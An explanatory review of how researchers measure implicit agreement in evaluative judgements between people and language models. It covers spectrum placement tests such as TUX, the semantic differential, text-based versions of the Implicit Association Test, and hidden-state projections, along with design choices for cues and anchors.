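# Measuring Implicit Alignment of Evaluative Judgements Between Humans and Language Models

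## What it means to agree without communicating

Implicit alignment of evaluative judgements is the degree to which two parties judge the same things alike when they answer separately and cannot confer. Psychologists have compared people's ratings with this in mind since the 1950s. Researchers now also compare people's ratings with those of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They usually ask a person and a model to place the same concept or situation, called the cue, on a continuous scale between two opposites. The scale is called a spectrum, and the description at either end is an anchor. A placement is the position that a person or model gives the cue, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

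Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TUX*, had people and models place the cue "bungee jumping" on a spectrum from "stressful" (0) to "thrilling" (1). Suppose a person chooses 0.80 and a model, asked separately, chooses 0.75. Several explanations fit this single pair of answers equally well. The two may feel much the same about bungee jumping. Perhaps most people call it thrilling, in which case any two respondents who give the usual answer will match. Perhaps the person has jumped and loved it, while the model reproduces the way people write about the sport. Or both may lean towards the right-hand end of every scale, whatever the cue.

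### From party game to test

The task comes from *Wavelength*, a party game designed by Alex Hague, Justin Vickers and Wolfgang Warsch, which CMYK Games released as a board game in 2019. Each round begins with two opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and a hidden target at a random point between them. One player, the Psychic, sees the target and gives a single clue. The Psychic's teammates discuss the clue and turn a dial to where they think the target lies, scoring more points the closer they get. Two teams compete in the board game, but all players cooperate in the app, which followed in 2022.

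In one round from *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), which used the game to test how well models understand language, the target was 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100). The clue was "early winter", and people who saw it guessed 76.3 on average. A good clue depends on who is listening, and players get better at judging this as they play. Morrison and colleagues, writing about the game in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), argue that the improvement comes at the end of a round, when teammates see the clue, target and guess together and correct their ideas of one another. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes only from their own play and some observation of strangers.

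Li and colleagues removed nearly all of this. In their version, called independent placement, the researchers write the cues, every participant guesses, and nobody sees anyone else's answer or learns how close it was. They collected placements from 241 people and 200 profile-conditioned agents, which are language models given a description of a person's background and asked to answer from that person's perspective. Their Tacit Understanding Index (TUX) scores each pair of person and agent by how close their placements are.

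Without the Psychic there is also no right answer. A guess of 76 in the game can be six points off, but no position for bungee jumping in the test is correct, so a placement can only be compared with someone else's. Skill at giving or reading hints no longer helps either, so any agreement has to come from what the two parties already knew or believed.

The human task kept part of the game. Li and colleagues told people that a like-minded peer had chosen the target and asked them to put the marker where their "other self" would. They prompted the agents to answer from their own personality, experiences and perspective. So the people were guessing a companion's answer while the agents were giving their own, which is a real mismatch in a study of agreement.

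### Evaluations, facts and opinions

One TUX item has respondents place "glass" between "durable" and "fragile". A person and a model will probably both place it near "fragile", which shows that both know glass breaks. People would answer alike whether they love or hate glass buildings. An evaluative stance, by contrast, is a lasting tendency to judge things as better or worse, attractive or unpleasant, acceptable or not. The item "a large party", placed between leaving early to rest and staying late to meet people, comes much closer to measuring such a stance.

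Many cues mix the two. One of the six items behind the main TUX results is "beach", placed between "calm" and "crowded", and where somebody places it may depend as much on which beach they have in mind as on whether they like beaches. Placing "smartphone" between "useful" and "harmful" requires both beliefs about what phones do to people and a decision about how much each effect matters.

A stance also differs from a stated opinion, which is a claim that somebody is prepared to assert, and the two can conflict in the same person. Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, discuss an objection by the psychologist Theodore Newcomb, who had noticed that people who rate the word "fascism" very unfavourably may agree with many Fascist beliefs. Osgood and his colleagues replied that the inconsistency lies in the people, not in the instrument. A researcher can expose it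 by asking people to rate a policy, such as "centralization of power in the hands of a strong leader", as well as the label.

### The semantic differential

Osgood and colleagues were defending the semantic differential, the direct ancestor of today's spectrum tests. A rater marks a concept, such as "father", on a series of seven-step scales between opposites like happy and sad, hard and soft, or slow and fast. They preferred this to open questions because many people cannot put their impressions into words. In an ice cream taste test, most people could produce only "creamy", "tasty" and a few other terms. Given the scales, the same people made many judgements quickly and confidently.

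In their first large analysis, the researchers had 100 students rate 20 concepts, among them "sin", "mother", "tornado" and "America", on 50 scales each. They then used factor analysis to find groups of scales whose ratings rose and fell together. The three main groups were evaluation (good–bad, pleasant–unpleasant), which accounted for 33.8 per cent of all the variation in the ratings, potency (strong–weak, large–small), which accounted for 7.6 per cent, and activity (fast–slow, active–passive), which accounted for 6.2 per cent. Together they accounted for almost half of the total variation, and nearly all of the variation that the analysis could trace to factors common to several scales. Evaluation's lead was partly due to the choice of scales, which favoured evaluative pairs, as the researchers acknowledged.

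Osgood and colleagues then identified a person's attitude towards a thing with its position on the evaluative dimension, which is close to what a spectrum test tries to capture. They saw early that this definition had limits. One of their respondents rated Black Americans as unfavourable, strong and active, while another rated them as equally unfavourable but weak and passive. Both had the same attitude score, but Osgood and colleagues expected the first to react with fear and avoidance and the second to behave differently. In a pilot study with 40 people, Tannenbaum compared ratings of Germans with answers about how much social contact the respondents would accept. Evaluation alone correlated with those answers at 0.22, and all three dimensions together at 0.78. For Chinese people the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and for Hindus from 0.59 to 0.72. Extra predictors cannot lower a correlation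 of this kind, and 40 people is a small sample, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

The book also contains a forerunner of the person-to-model score. A concept's ratings on the three dimensions place it at a point in space, and the difference between two concepts is the distance between their points, D = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²), where each d is the gap on one dimension. One respondent gave "quicksand" the scores −3, 3, −3 and "white rose buds" the scores 3, −3, −3. The gaps are 6, 6 and 0, so D is √72, or about 8.5. The same formula can compare two people who rate the same concepts. Osgood and colleagues called the result their "conceptual congruence", but had explored this use only casually.

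*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares a new survey, in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on 32 scales, with the patterns of internal activity that the same words produce in several open models. In both the survey and the models, the strongest dimension ran from positive to negative. The second and third dimensions matched less well one for one. Since a broad contrast between good and bad organises both, almost any competent model can be expected to agree with people to some extent on evaluative spectrums.

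However, a scale gives the respondent the dimension to judge on, and this matters more for models than it did for the ice-cream tasters. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models that rated 93 words on named dimensions, including emotion and sociality, reached 78.4 per cent of the human ceiling (the best score the human data allow). When they described the same words freely, they reached 31.8 per cent. A model that matches a person on "stressful" against "thrilling" can evidently apply that contrast when given it, but it might not mention stress or thrill in its own account of bungee jumping.

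### Why people who have not spoken might agree

Li and colleagues build on three older ideas about coordination, each of which leads to a different expectation about silent agreement.

Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991) described common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation treat as mutually recognised. Talking adds to this common ground, while people who have not talked can rely only on what they presume from a shared language, country or trade. They should therefore agree most where their backgrounds overlap and that shared background determines the answer. A model trained on human writing may have absorbed many of the same assumptions, but they are not mutually recognised, because neither the person nor the model has information about what the other assumes.

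In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described focal points, which are options that stand out enough for people who want to make the same choice to converge on them without communicating. Two strangers who have to name the same number between 0 and 100 might both try 50. The middle and ends of a spectrum stand out in much the same way, so this sort of agreement would cluster there without revealing anything about taste. It also depends on wanting to match. People in the TUX study were trying to find their other self's answer, but the agents' prompt included no such goal.

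Shared reality theory, which E. Tory Higgins and colleagues set out in 2021, holds that people want others to share their inner view of the world and adjust their own view to make that happen. Old friends should therefore agree without talking, because they have spent years converging, while strangers should agree only to the extent that they share a culture. People also want to feel that somebody else sees things as they do, and a test without feedback cannot give them that feeling, even if their placements match exactly.

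### Other things that "alignment" means

In AI research, "alignment" more often refers to whether a model does what people want. The simplest case is following instructions, which has little to do with independent placement on a scale, because a model asked for a number from 0 to 100 can follow the instruction by giving any number in that range. Another case is completing a task. Researchers who study cooperation between people and models typically score accuracy, efficiency or payoff, in settings such as the word game Codenames or building with blocks. Li and colleagues object that these settings keep a stated goal, a channel for talking or a shared reward, so a model can do well by following conversational signals without sharing its partner's views. They have in mind a collaborator who must work out what someone means by "this feels too cold" when there is no score to aim for.

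Developers also train models on human preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. This targets a population's preferences about replies. It may well shift where a model places bungee jumping, but it does not measure the result. A model that nearly everyone finds helpful could still put "a large party" where a particular user never would.

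### How a model produces a rating

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Researchers extract a rating from these probabilities in several ways.

The simplest way to get a rating from a language model is to describe the scale, ask for one number and draw an answer at random according to the model's probabilities. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did this five times per word with ten models and more than 100,000 words. They also ran the models in a deterministic mode, which always takes the most probable token. In all ten models, the averages of the random draws correlated slightly better with human ratings than the deterministic answers did, by 0.032 on average.

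Researchers with access to a model's probabilities do not need to sample its answers. *On the Same Wavelength?* used the probability of each value from 0 to 100 in steps of five, and took 32 samples from models that did not offer such access. In one of their experiments, Kozlowski and Boutyline compared only the probabilities of the two anchor words, such as how likely "beautiful" and "ugly" were to complete a sentence about the cue. The agents in the TUX study had to write what each end of the spectrum would mean for the cue, then a few sentences of reasoning, and then a number. These procedures may not yield the same placement from the same model.

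### Three questions about a match

"Implicit" cannot mean the same thing in every study, because Osgood and colleagues told their raters to work fast and give first impressions, whereas the agents of Li and colleagues set out their reasons before answering. A model's judgement might match that of the average person, which the model could pick up from the mass of human writing, or that of the particular person being compared. Agreement also does not necessarily indicate shared values. Two parties can both rate bungee jumping at 0.80 because both love risk, or because one of them does and the other has learned what people who love risk tend to write.

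## Three senses in which a judgement can be implicit

Someone's judgement of bungee jumping may be implicit because it is automatic, with fear or excitement felt on reading or hearing the words, before any thought. It may be implicit because a researcher measured it indirectly, without asking for an opinion of bungee jumping. Or it may be implicit because the person gave it independently, with no feedback, no contact with the other party and no stated right answer.

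Independent placement is implicit only in the sense that the judgements are independent. In the TUX study, Li and colleagues named the cue and both anchors and asked directly for a position, and their agents wrote out reasons before giving a number.

Independence applies to models and is easier to arrange for them than for people, because a researcher can put each item in a fresh conversation, where the model has no record of its own earlier answers or anyone else's. But this covers only the test itself, since developers have already rewarded some of the model's judgements in training and discouraged others, much as family and friends have reacted to a person's judgements for years.

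The automatic and indirect senses are harder to apply, partly because researchers often conflate them. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. People may reason carefully during an indirect test or answer a direct question without thinking. Psychologists call an attitude implicit if automatic processing produces it. Researchers who study language models have borrowed the word, but they mostly call a bias implicit if it appears under indirect questioning.

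### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known attempt to measure automatic judgements indirectly is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. In one version, words appear on a screen one at a time and the person sorts them with two keys as fast as possible. Some words name flowers or insects, and others are pleasant or unpleasant. At first, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other key with unpleasant ones. Then the researcher swaps the pairing, so that insects share a key with pleasant words. Most people take longer after the swap. The researcher measures this delay and never asks whether the person likes insects.

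The usual score, D, is the difference between a person's average times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of that person's times. If somebody averages 700 milliseconds with the familiar pairing and 900 with the swapped one, and the spread is 250, D is 200/250, or 0.8. Dividing by the spread stops slow and erratic people from getting high scores merely because all their times are long. D runs from −2 to 2, and zero means the pairing made no difference.

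Psychologists disagree about what D measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) notes that IAT scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes that people report. The traditional explanation is that the test reveals personal attitudes that people cannot or will not express. A rival explanation, which has gained ground over the past decade, is that it reflects regularities in a person's surroundings. On this view, someone who has always heard insects mentioned together with dirt and disease will be slow to pair them with "pleasant", even if they like insects. If the rival explanation is right, the IAT is a poor guide to a person's evaluative stance, but it is easier to see how a model could share the associations, since models learn from which words occur together.

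### A word-association test for models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the IAT into a test that works through text alone. The prompt contains two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half to do with weddings and home and half with offices and careers. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

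bias = (share of home words given to Julia) + (share of office words given to Ben) − 1

and runs from −1 to 1. If Julia gets all seven home words and Ben all seven office words, it is 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 1. If Julia gets three of the seven home words and Ben six of the seven office words, it is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words that each name received, which would make the second score 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The paper's own worked example and the later study by Apsel and Jones use the version given here.)

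Models that look unbiased under direct questioning often get high bias scores on this test. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions that didn't give enough information to choose between people from two groups, it correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. Yet in one response to the word test, GPT-4 matched all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black". Across eight models, the researchers found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models, tested in English and Spanish, showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" in the word test.

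The indirect sense applies to models too, because it describes the question and assumes nothing about what goes on in the respondent. It is less certain whether the scores predict a model's other behaviour. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 take the word test and then make a related decision, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each one-point rise in the bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, both tasks were in the same prompt, so GPT-4 had its own word pairings in its context when it made the decision, and it may simply have continued the pattern. Bai and colleagues note that the decision closely mirrors the word test.

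Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, kept the tasks separate and found a much weaker relationship between them. Twenty-four models sorted words as "self-interest" or "other-interest" and also chose between selfish and generous options in short scenarios. The word scores hardly predicted the choices (r = 0.22, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.19 to 0.57). But the words included "selfish", "greedy", "generous" and "altruistic", so a model could score well just by knowing what they mean. The average score was 0.87 out of 1, which left little variation for predicting the choices. Andric accepts that the test measures explicit associations between meanings, but keeps the name IAT because its words and basic logic come from the human version and because the name is widely known.

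According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), Ma and colleagues adapted the IAT to measure a model's sentiment towards neutral words and found correlations above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the model later wrote. This makes sense if both tasks draw on the same associations between words. The result is stronger evidence than Andric's for predicting a model's tone, but it does not extend to the model's choices.

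### What could count as automatic in a model

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so response time is a poor measure of how difficult a pairing was. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) instead counts the tokens in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. Lee and Lai told each model to follow either the familiar rule (flowers go with pleasant, insects with unpleasant) or its reverse, and then gave it a single word to sort.

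All five models in the study wrote more when the rule paired flowers with "unpleasant" and insects with "pleasant", or musical instruments with "unpleasant" and weapons with "pleasant". Over all ten versions of the test, OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 per cent more reasoning tokens on average for the reversed pairings. On race and gender, four models mostly still wrote more for the reversed pairings, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote more under the stereotypical rule. It also refused about a fifth of all its tasks, nearly all of them about race, and named the IAT 1,672 times in its reasoning. On these topics the token count evidently reflects safety training as well as association.

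The analogy with reaction time has a further weakness. A person taking the IAT has to answer quickly, and a delay shows an association interfering before the person can deliberate. The models were under no time pressure, and reasoning tokens are the closest thing a model has to deliberation. Lee and Lai claim only that some pairings require more processing than others. They leave aside the other things psychologists mean by "automatic", such as being unintended or hard to control.

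Apsel and Jones gave the word-association test to models without and then with reasoning. If reasoning does for a model what deliberation does for a person, it should weaken associations of every kind. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score over 15 stereotypes fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but this compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell only from 0.52 to 0.49. Llama 3.3, which had no reasoning switch and was instead told to think step by step, stayed at 0.46.

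A second experiment used words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside good or bad things. People typically "restore" peace and health, but "cause" damage and illness. Without reasoning, the models tended to match words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones, although their direct ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly. With four words in each group, that check could easily have missed a difference. Turning reasoning on did not significantly change the matching in any model.

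This counts against the simple view that a model answers automatically until reasoning makes it deliberate. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values that developers have trained into the model. Developers train models to avoid racial stereotypes, but they have no particular reason to train away the unpleasant associations of "cause". If so, asking a model for reasons before it places a cue on a spectrum could change the placement a good deal for a cue such as "immigration" and hardly at all for "beach". This is a guess, because Apsel and Jones did not test such placements.

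### Attitudes to Straattaal, measured both ways

Oldenhof and colleagues ran the closest comparison so far between people and models on implicit and explicit measures of the same attitude. They studied attitudes to Straattaal ("street language"), a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and takes many words from Sranan (a language of Suriname), Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Earlier research had found that Dutch speakers associate it with young, urban, working-class men from migrant families.

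The researchers recruited 90 native speakers of Dutch living in the Netherlands and kept 83, after excluding seven who reported distractions. In the IAT, participants sorted six Straattaal words, such as *doekoe* (money) and *osso* (house), their Standard Dutch equivalents, and names that a pretest had shown to suggest a migration background (Mohamed, Samira) or none (Martijn, Laura). They were much quicker when Straattaal shared a key with the names that suggested a migration background, and the average D was high, at 0.99.

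The explicit task was effectively a spectrum test. People rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch separately on sliders from 0 to 100 between two opposed labels, and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other. On the slider for migration background, the gap was 45 points in the stereotypical direction. Gaps for age, class, gender and region ranged from 25 to 42 points. On the slider from negative to positive, people rated Straattaal 44 points below Standard Dutch. People who showed a stronger association on the IAT were only slightly more likely to show a stronger one on the migration slider (a correlation of 0.19, which could be due to chance).

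Seven models then did the same slider task, along with a Dutch version of the word-association test. The word test used 75 Straattaal words that were chosen because the models could explain them, and the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. In some prompts the researchers told the model to answer as someone who uses Straattaal, in others as someone who does not, and in the rest they gave no such instruction. The figures for models in the table combine all three kinds of prompt.

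| Respondent | Word-association score (−1 to 1) | Gap on migration slider (points) | Gap on negative–positive slider (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 45 | 44 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 44 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 | −10 |

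Positive numbers indicate stereotypical results, which in the last column means that Straattaal got the less favourable rating. The human word-association score comes from a separate group of 40 people, because the original 83 took the IAT instead.

Most of the models agreed closely with people about who speaks Straattaal but much less about how good it is, and only the second kind of agreement is evaluative. Part of the difference comes from the instructions. When models were told to answer as users of Straattaal, they rated it above Standard Dutch, which lowers the averages in the last column. The negative–positive gap was about 21 points wider for human non-users than for human users, whereas changing the models' instruction from user to non-user widened it by 68 points. The models seem to have exaggerated the difference between the groups, although the human figure is imprecise because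 only 62 people gave consistent answers about whether they used Straattaal.

GPT-5.1's average slider ratings for the two varieties correlated with people's at 0.94, and Gemma 3 27B's at 0.37. For the gaps between the varieties, the correlations ranged from −0.54 to 0.71. These figures are unstable because there are only six gaps to compare, but they show that a model can match people's ratings quite well in general and still miss the contrast a researcher cares about.

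Oldenhof and colleagues doubt that "implicit" is the right word for what the models did. One reason is the results from an additional group of 40 people, who took the word-association test in the form given to the models. In 100 of their 160 completed tests, they assigned every Straattaal word to the name suggesting a migration background and every Standard Dutch word to the other name. The researchers suspect that these people spotted the two categories and deliberately applied a rule to the whole list. If the test does not measure automatic attitudes in people, a model's score on it can hardly be evidence of automatic attitudes in the model. The test instead gives an indirect measure of an explicit association.

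Their other reason is that the two measures were correlated in models but not in people. Models with higher word-association scores tended to have wider gaps on the migration slider. The correlation was 0.58 when the prompt did not name the varieties and social groups, and higher when it did (the paper gives both 0.67 and 0.73). Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that a model uses one set of learned associations for both tasks, whereas people have two partly separate kinds of processing.

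That may be so, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. The 83 people held fairly similar views, which tends to lower a correlation. The seven models ranged from almost no association to a nearly complete one, and the calculation mixed answers given under different instructions. Both would raise the models' correlation, whether a model has one kind of processing or several. The 40 people's answers are enough on their own to support the doubt about the word "implicit".

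### Reading a judgement from hidden states

All of these tests still need the model to answer something, but a researcher with access to a model's internal workings can do without an answer. As a model reads a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises the list from layer to layer. The numbers act as coordinates that give each word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared models with a survey of 360 words on 32 scales, and used these positions to rate every word without asking the model for a rating.

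They first computed a vector for each word. They put the word into four short prompts, one of them a request to define it, and recorded the hidden states at one layer as the model read each prompt. In Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of their two main models, this layer was halfway through the network. The word's vector was the average of these hidden states over all the tokens and all four prompts.

Next they built an axis for each scale. For the scale from good to bad, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and found a vector for each word in the same way. They subtracted the negative word's vector from the positive word's in each pair, then averaged the ten differences to reduce the effect of any one pair's peculiarities. The result is a direction in the space that runs from bad to good.

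To rate a word, they measured how far it lies along the axis. This is its projection:

p = (w · a) / ‖a‖

Here w is the word's vector, a is the axis, ‖a‖ is the length of the axis, and w · a is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The following made-up example uses two dimensions and two pairs of words. Let "beautiful" be (4, 5) and "ugly" be (0, 1), so their difference is (4, 4). Let "pretty" be (3, 5) and "hideous" be (1, 1), so their difference is (2, 4). The axis is the average of the two differences, (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If "piano" is at (2, 1), its projection is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. If "army" is at (−1, −2), its projection is (−3 − 8)/5 = −2.2. So "piano" lies towards the beautiful end of this axis and "army" towards the ugly end.

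Finally, Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the projections of the 360 words on each scale with the average ratings from their 1,750 respondents. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale. The correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, depending on the scale. The small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did slightly better than the large one, and two Qwen models gave similar results. Where people's ratings on two scales tended to rise and fall together, the corresponding axes also tended to point in similar directions.

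A correlation of this kind could exist without influencing what the model writes. To check, Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the hidden states and observed the answers. They asked the model whether it associated a word more with, say, "soft" or "hard". While the model processed the question, they shifted the word's hidden state along a different axis, such as the one from ugly to beautiful, by a third of the hidden state's length.

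In the made-up example, the vector for "piano" has a length of √5, or about 2.24, so the push is about 0.74. The ugly–beautiful axis points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so a push along it moves "piano" from (2, 1) to about (2.44, 1.59). Its projection on that axis rises by the full 0.74, from 2 to 2.74. Suppose the hard–soft axis points in the direction (1, 0). The projection of "piano" on that axis also rises, from 2 to about 2.44. This rise of 0.44 is 0.6 times the push, because 0.6 is the cosine of the angle between the two axes. The cosine is 1 when two axes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

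Geometry guarantees that the projection will move in this way. It doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will change to match, but they did. Pushing a word towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it soft, and across all pairs of scales the side effects were larger where the axes pointed in more similar directions. The side effects were much weaker in the large model, but so was the effect on the target scale. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions when it rates words, at least for ratings given as a choice between two anchors.

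Projections are indirect because the researchers work out the rating themselves. They are also closer to automatic than any written answer, because the model has not yet produced any reasoning. It is less clear what they capture. To write sensibly about armies and pianos, a model needs to represent how people generally feel about them, which is what the survey averages measure. A high correlation on the scale from good to bad therefore shows that the model represents a common evaluation. It does not show whether the model would act on that evaluation or how closely it agrees with any single respondent.

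### Similar representations need not be evaluative

Many researchers compare people and models without choosing an axis. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models which of two things was more like a third. They used 35,000 judgements from each model to build a map of 128 objects, with similar objects close together, and compared it with a map built from the judgements of more than 12,000 people. They preferred this to reading hidden states because there is no general way to find which parts of different models encode semantic knowledge, and because people and models can take almost the same test.

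Tests like this are indirect in a strong sense, because the respondent never sees a scale. But without a scale, it is unclear what the respondents agree about. For example, a person and a model could produce very similar maps by separating animals from tools, even if they shared no preferences.

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, found a hidden dimension of this sort. They showed 40 German speakers three nouns at a time and asked which was the odd one out, covering all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns across the group. They used the answers to work out how similar people found each pair of nouns, and compared this with the distances between the same nouns in five language models. The correlations were highest for two simple models that give each word one fixed vector, word2vec (0.53) and fastText (0.51), and lowest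 for GPT-2 (0.14).

They then removed concreteness, the extent to which a word refers to something people can see or touch, such as "table" as opposed to "justice". For each model, they estimated how much of every word's vector could be predicted from its concreteness rating, subtracted that part, and compared the remaining distances with the human judgements again. The correlations fell by 20.6 per cent on average, and by 26 per cent for word2vec, although nobody had mentioned concreteness to the participants during this task. Removing valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a word is, had a smaller effect, which was significant in only two of the five models.

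So part of the similarity between people and these models comes from concreteness, which has nothing to do with good and bad. The exact share should not be carried over to other studies, because Iaia and colleagues chose nouns that varied widely in concreteness but were alike in other ways. This made concreteness unusually likely to matter and left little room for valence to do so. They also used old models and took each word's vector from the first stage of processing, before the model had combined it with any context. About four-fifths of the correlation remained after accounting for concreteness, so concreteness explains only part of it.

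A general similarity score cannot support a claim about shared evaluations. To call the similarity evaluative, a researcher would have to show that it shrinks when valence is removed, or measure it on an evaluative axis, as Kozlowski and Boutyline did. Using words that differ mainly in how people feel about them would also help. Studdiford and colleagues partly did this by repeating their analysis on 213 emotion words. These words are all abstract, so a model gains little by distinguishing concrete words from abstract ones.

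## Choosing the concepts, the scales and the instructions

The design decisions that create or remove ways for human and model judgements to agree include the choice of words, the anchors, the instructions, the response format and the method of getting a number out of a model.

### Cues that people disagree about

A test measures knowledge if everyone places a cue in the same spot, as with "glass" between "durable" and "fragile", and noise if people's answers scatter at random. The choice of cues therefore depends on the test's purpose. *On the Same Wavelength?* studied language understanding, so its researchers kept 50 of the game's roughly 200 pairs of opposites, choosing ones they considered less subjective. Li and colleagues wanted cues with several plausible placements, because a test of evaluative stance works only if people differ.

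Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, screened scales with a disagreement ratio. It compares how much raters differ about one concept with how much the concepts differ from each other:

R = (average spread of the ratings of a single concept) / (spread of the concepts' average ratings)

Both spreads are standard deviations. The following made-up example has four people rate two concepts on two scales from 1 to 7.

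| Scale | Ratings of "kitten" | Ratings of "motorbike" | Average spread within a concept | Spread between concepts | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small–large | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Unpleasant–pleasant | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

On size, every rating is one step from its concept's average, so the spread within each concept is 1. The two averages, 2 and 6, are each two steps from their midpoint, so the spread between concepts is 2. On pleasantness, the spread within a concept is 1 for the kitten and 3 for the motorbike, an average of 2. The concepts' averages are 6 and 4, so the spread between concepts is only 1.

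Huynh applied the ratio to human ratings of everyday objects and kept four scales: whether an object is manmade (0.379), its size (0.409), how easy it is to hold (0.658) and whether it moves (0.735). Huynh dropped arousal (3.53), preciousness (1.62) and pleasantness (1.14) because their ratios were above 1. Another reason was that Huynh was building a game in which a player points to a hidden pair of objects by choosing a description from a fixed menu, and "pleasant" evaluates an object more than it describes one.

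People agree much more on how big a motorbike is than on whether they like it, so evaluative scales are the most likely to fail a screen for agreement. A researcher who wanted to study evaluations but applied the screen strictly would end up testing factual judgements instead.

Average ratings can still be useful when the ratio, R, is high. When n people rate each concept, chance accounts for roughly R²/n of the variation between averages. Huynh used ratings from *THINGSplus* (Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart, 2023), which has about 37 usable pleasantness ratings for each object, so the share for pleasantness is 1.14²/37, or about 3.5 per cent. Pleasantness is therefore still suitable for comparing a model with the average person, even though it fails Huynh's screen. For arousal, with about 47 ratings per object, the share is about 27 per cent. These figures fit a check in *THINGSplus* that split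 the raters into random halves and compared their averages. Consistency was 0.97 on average across the properties but only 0.69 for arousal.

To compare a model with one particular person, the researcher needs cues that people rate differently from each other but consistently over time. In the example, two of the four raters gave the motorbike 7 and the other two gave it 1. This spread reflects taste if all four would give the same ratings next week, and noise if they would swap answers. R is 2 in both cases, so the only way to find out is to ask the same people again.

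*Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise*, which covers 24,000 Dutch words, reached its target reliability of 0.8 on every scale except surprise. The data do not show whether people disagree about which words convey surprise or were tired by the time they rated it, since it came last for each word.

Asking twice also works for tests like TUX, where each cue has its own pair of anchors. The disagreement ratio needs several concepts on the same scale, so a researcher cannot compute it for a single cue such as "bungee jumping".

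### Anchors that are not opposites

A scale between "calm" and "crowded" mixes two different scales, because the opposite of a calm beach is a rough or noisy one and the opposite of a crowded beach is an empty one. One person might picture a half-full beach with a moderate breeze, and another a packed beach where everyone is asleep. Both might choose 0.5, and a similarity score would count this as a perfect match. A scale between "stressful" and "thrilling" has a milder form of the same problem. Bungee jumping can be both, and someone who finds it dull has no suitable rating to choose.

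A researcher can test whether two anchors are opposites by asking about each one separately, for example by asking people to rate how calm a beach is from 0 to 1, and then how crowded it is. If the anchors are true opposites, the two answers should add up to about 1. Someone picturing a half-full beach might answer 0.5 and 0.5, but someone picturing a sleeping crowd might answer 0.9 and 0.9, which adds up to 1.8. If the sums vary a lot between people, a single placement between the anchors mixes two judgements, and the researcher can't tell from it how each person weighed them.

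Raters can also understand anchors differently from how the researcher intended. Stoinski and colleagues first asked how calming or arousing each object was, and raters tended to call unpleasant objects more arousing (a correlation of −0.77 with pleasantness). They had apparently associated arousal with spiders and weapons, and not with puppies and gifts, which can be just as exciting. The researchers collected the ratings again after explaining that arousal is separate from pleasantness and giving both pleasant and unpleasant examples. Consistency was still so low that they added another 20 ratings per object, and the final averages correlated at only 0.41 with those from other studies.

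Arousal ratings were also less reliable than valence ratings (0.82 against 0.90) in *When the meaningless make sense*, a study of Spanish words and invented words. For the real words, the average ratings correlated with earlier norms at 0.75 for arousal and 0.93 for valence. A scale from unpleasant to pleasant is therefore a safer choice than one from calm to excited, if only because people understand it more consistently.

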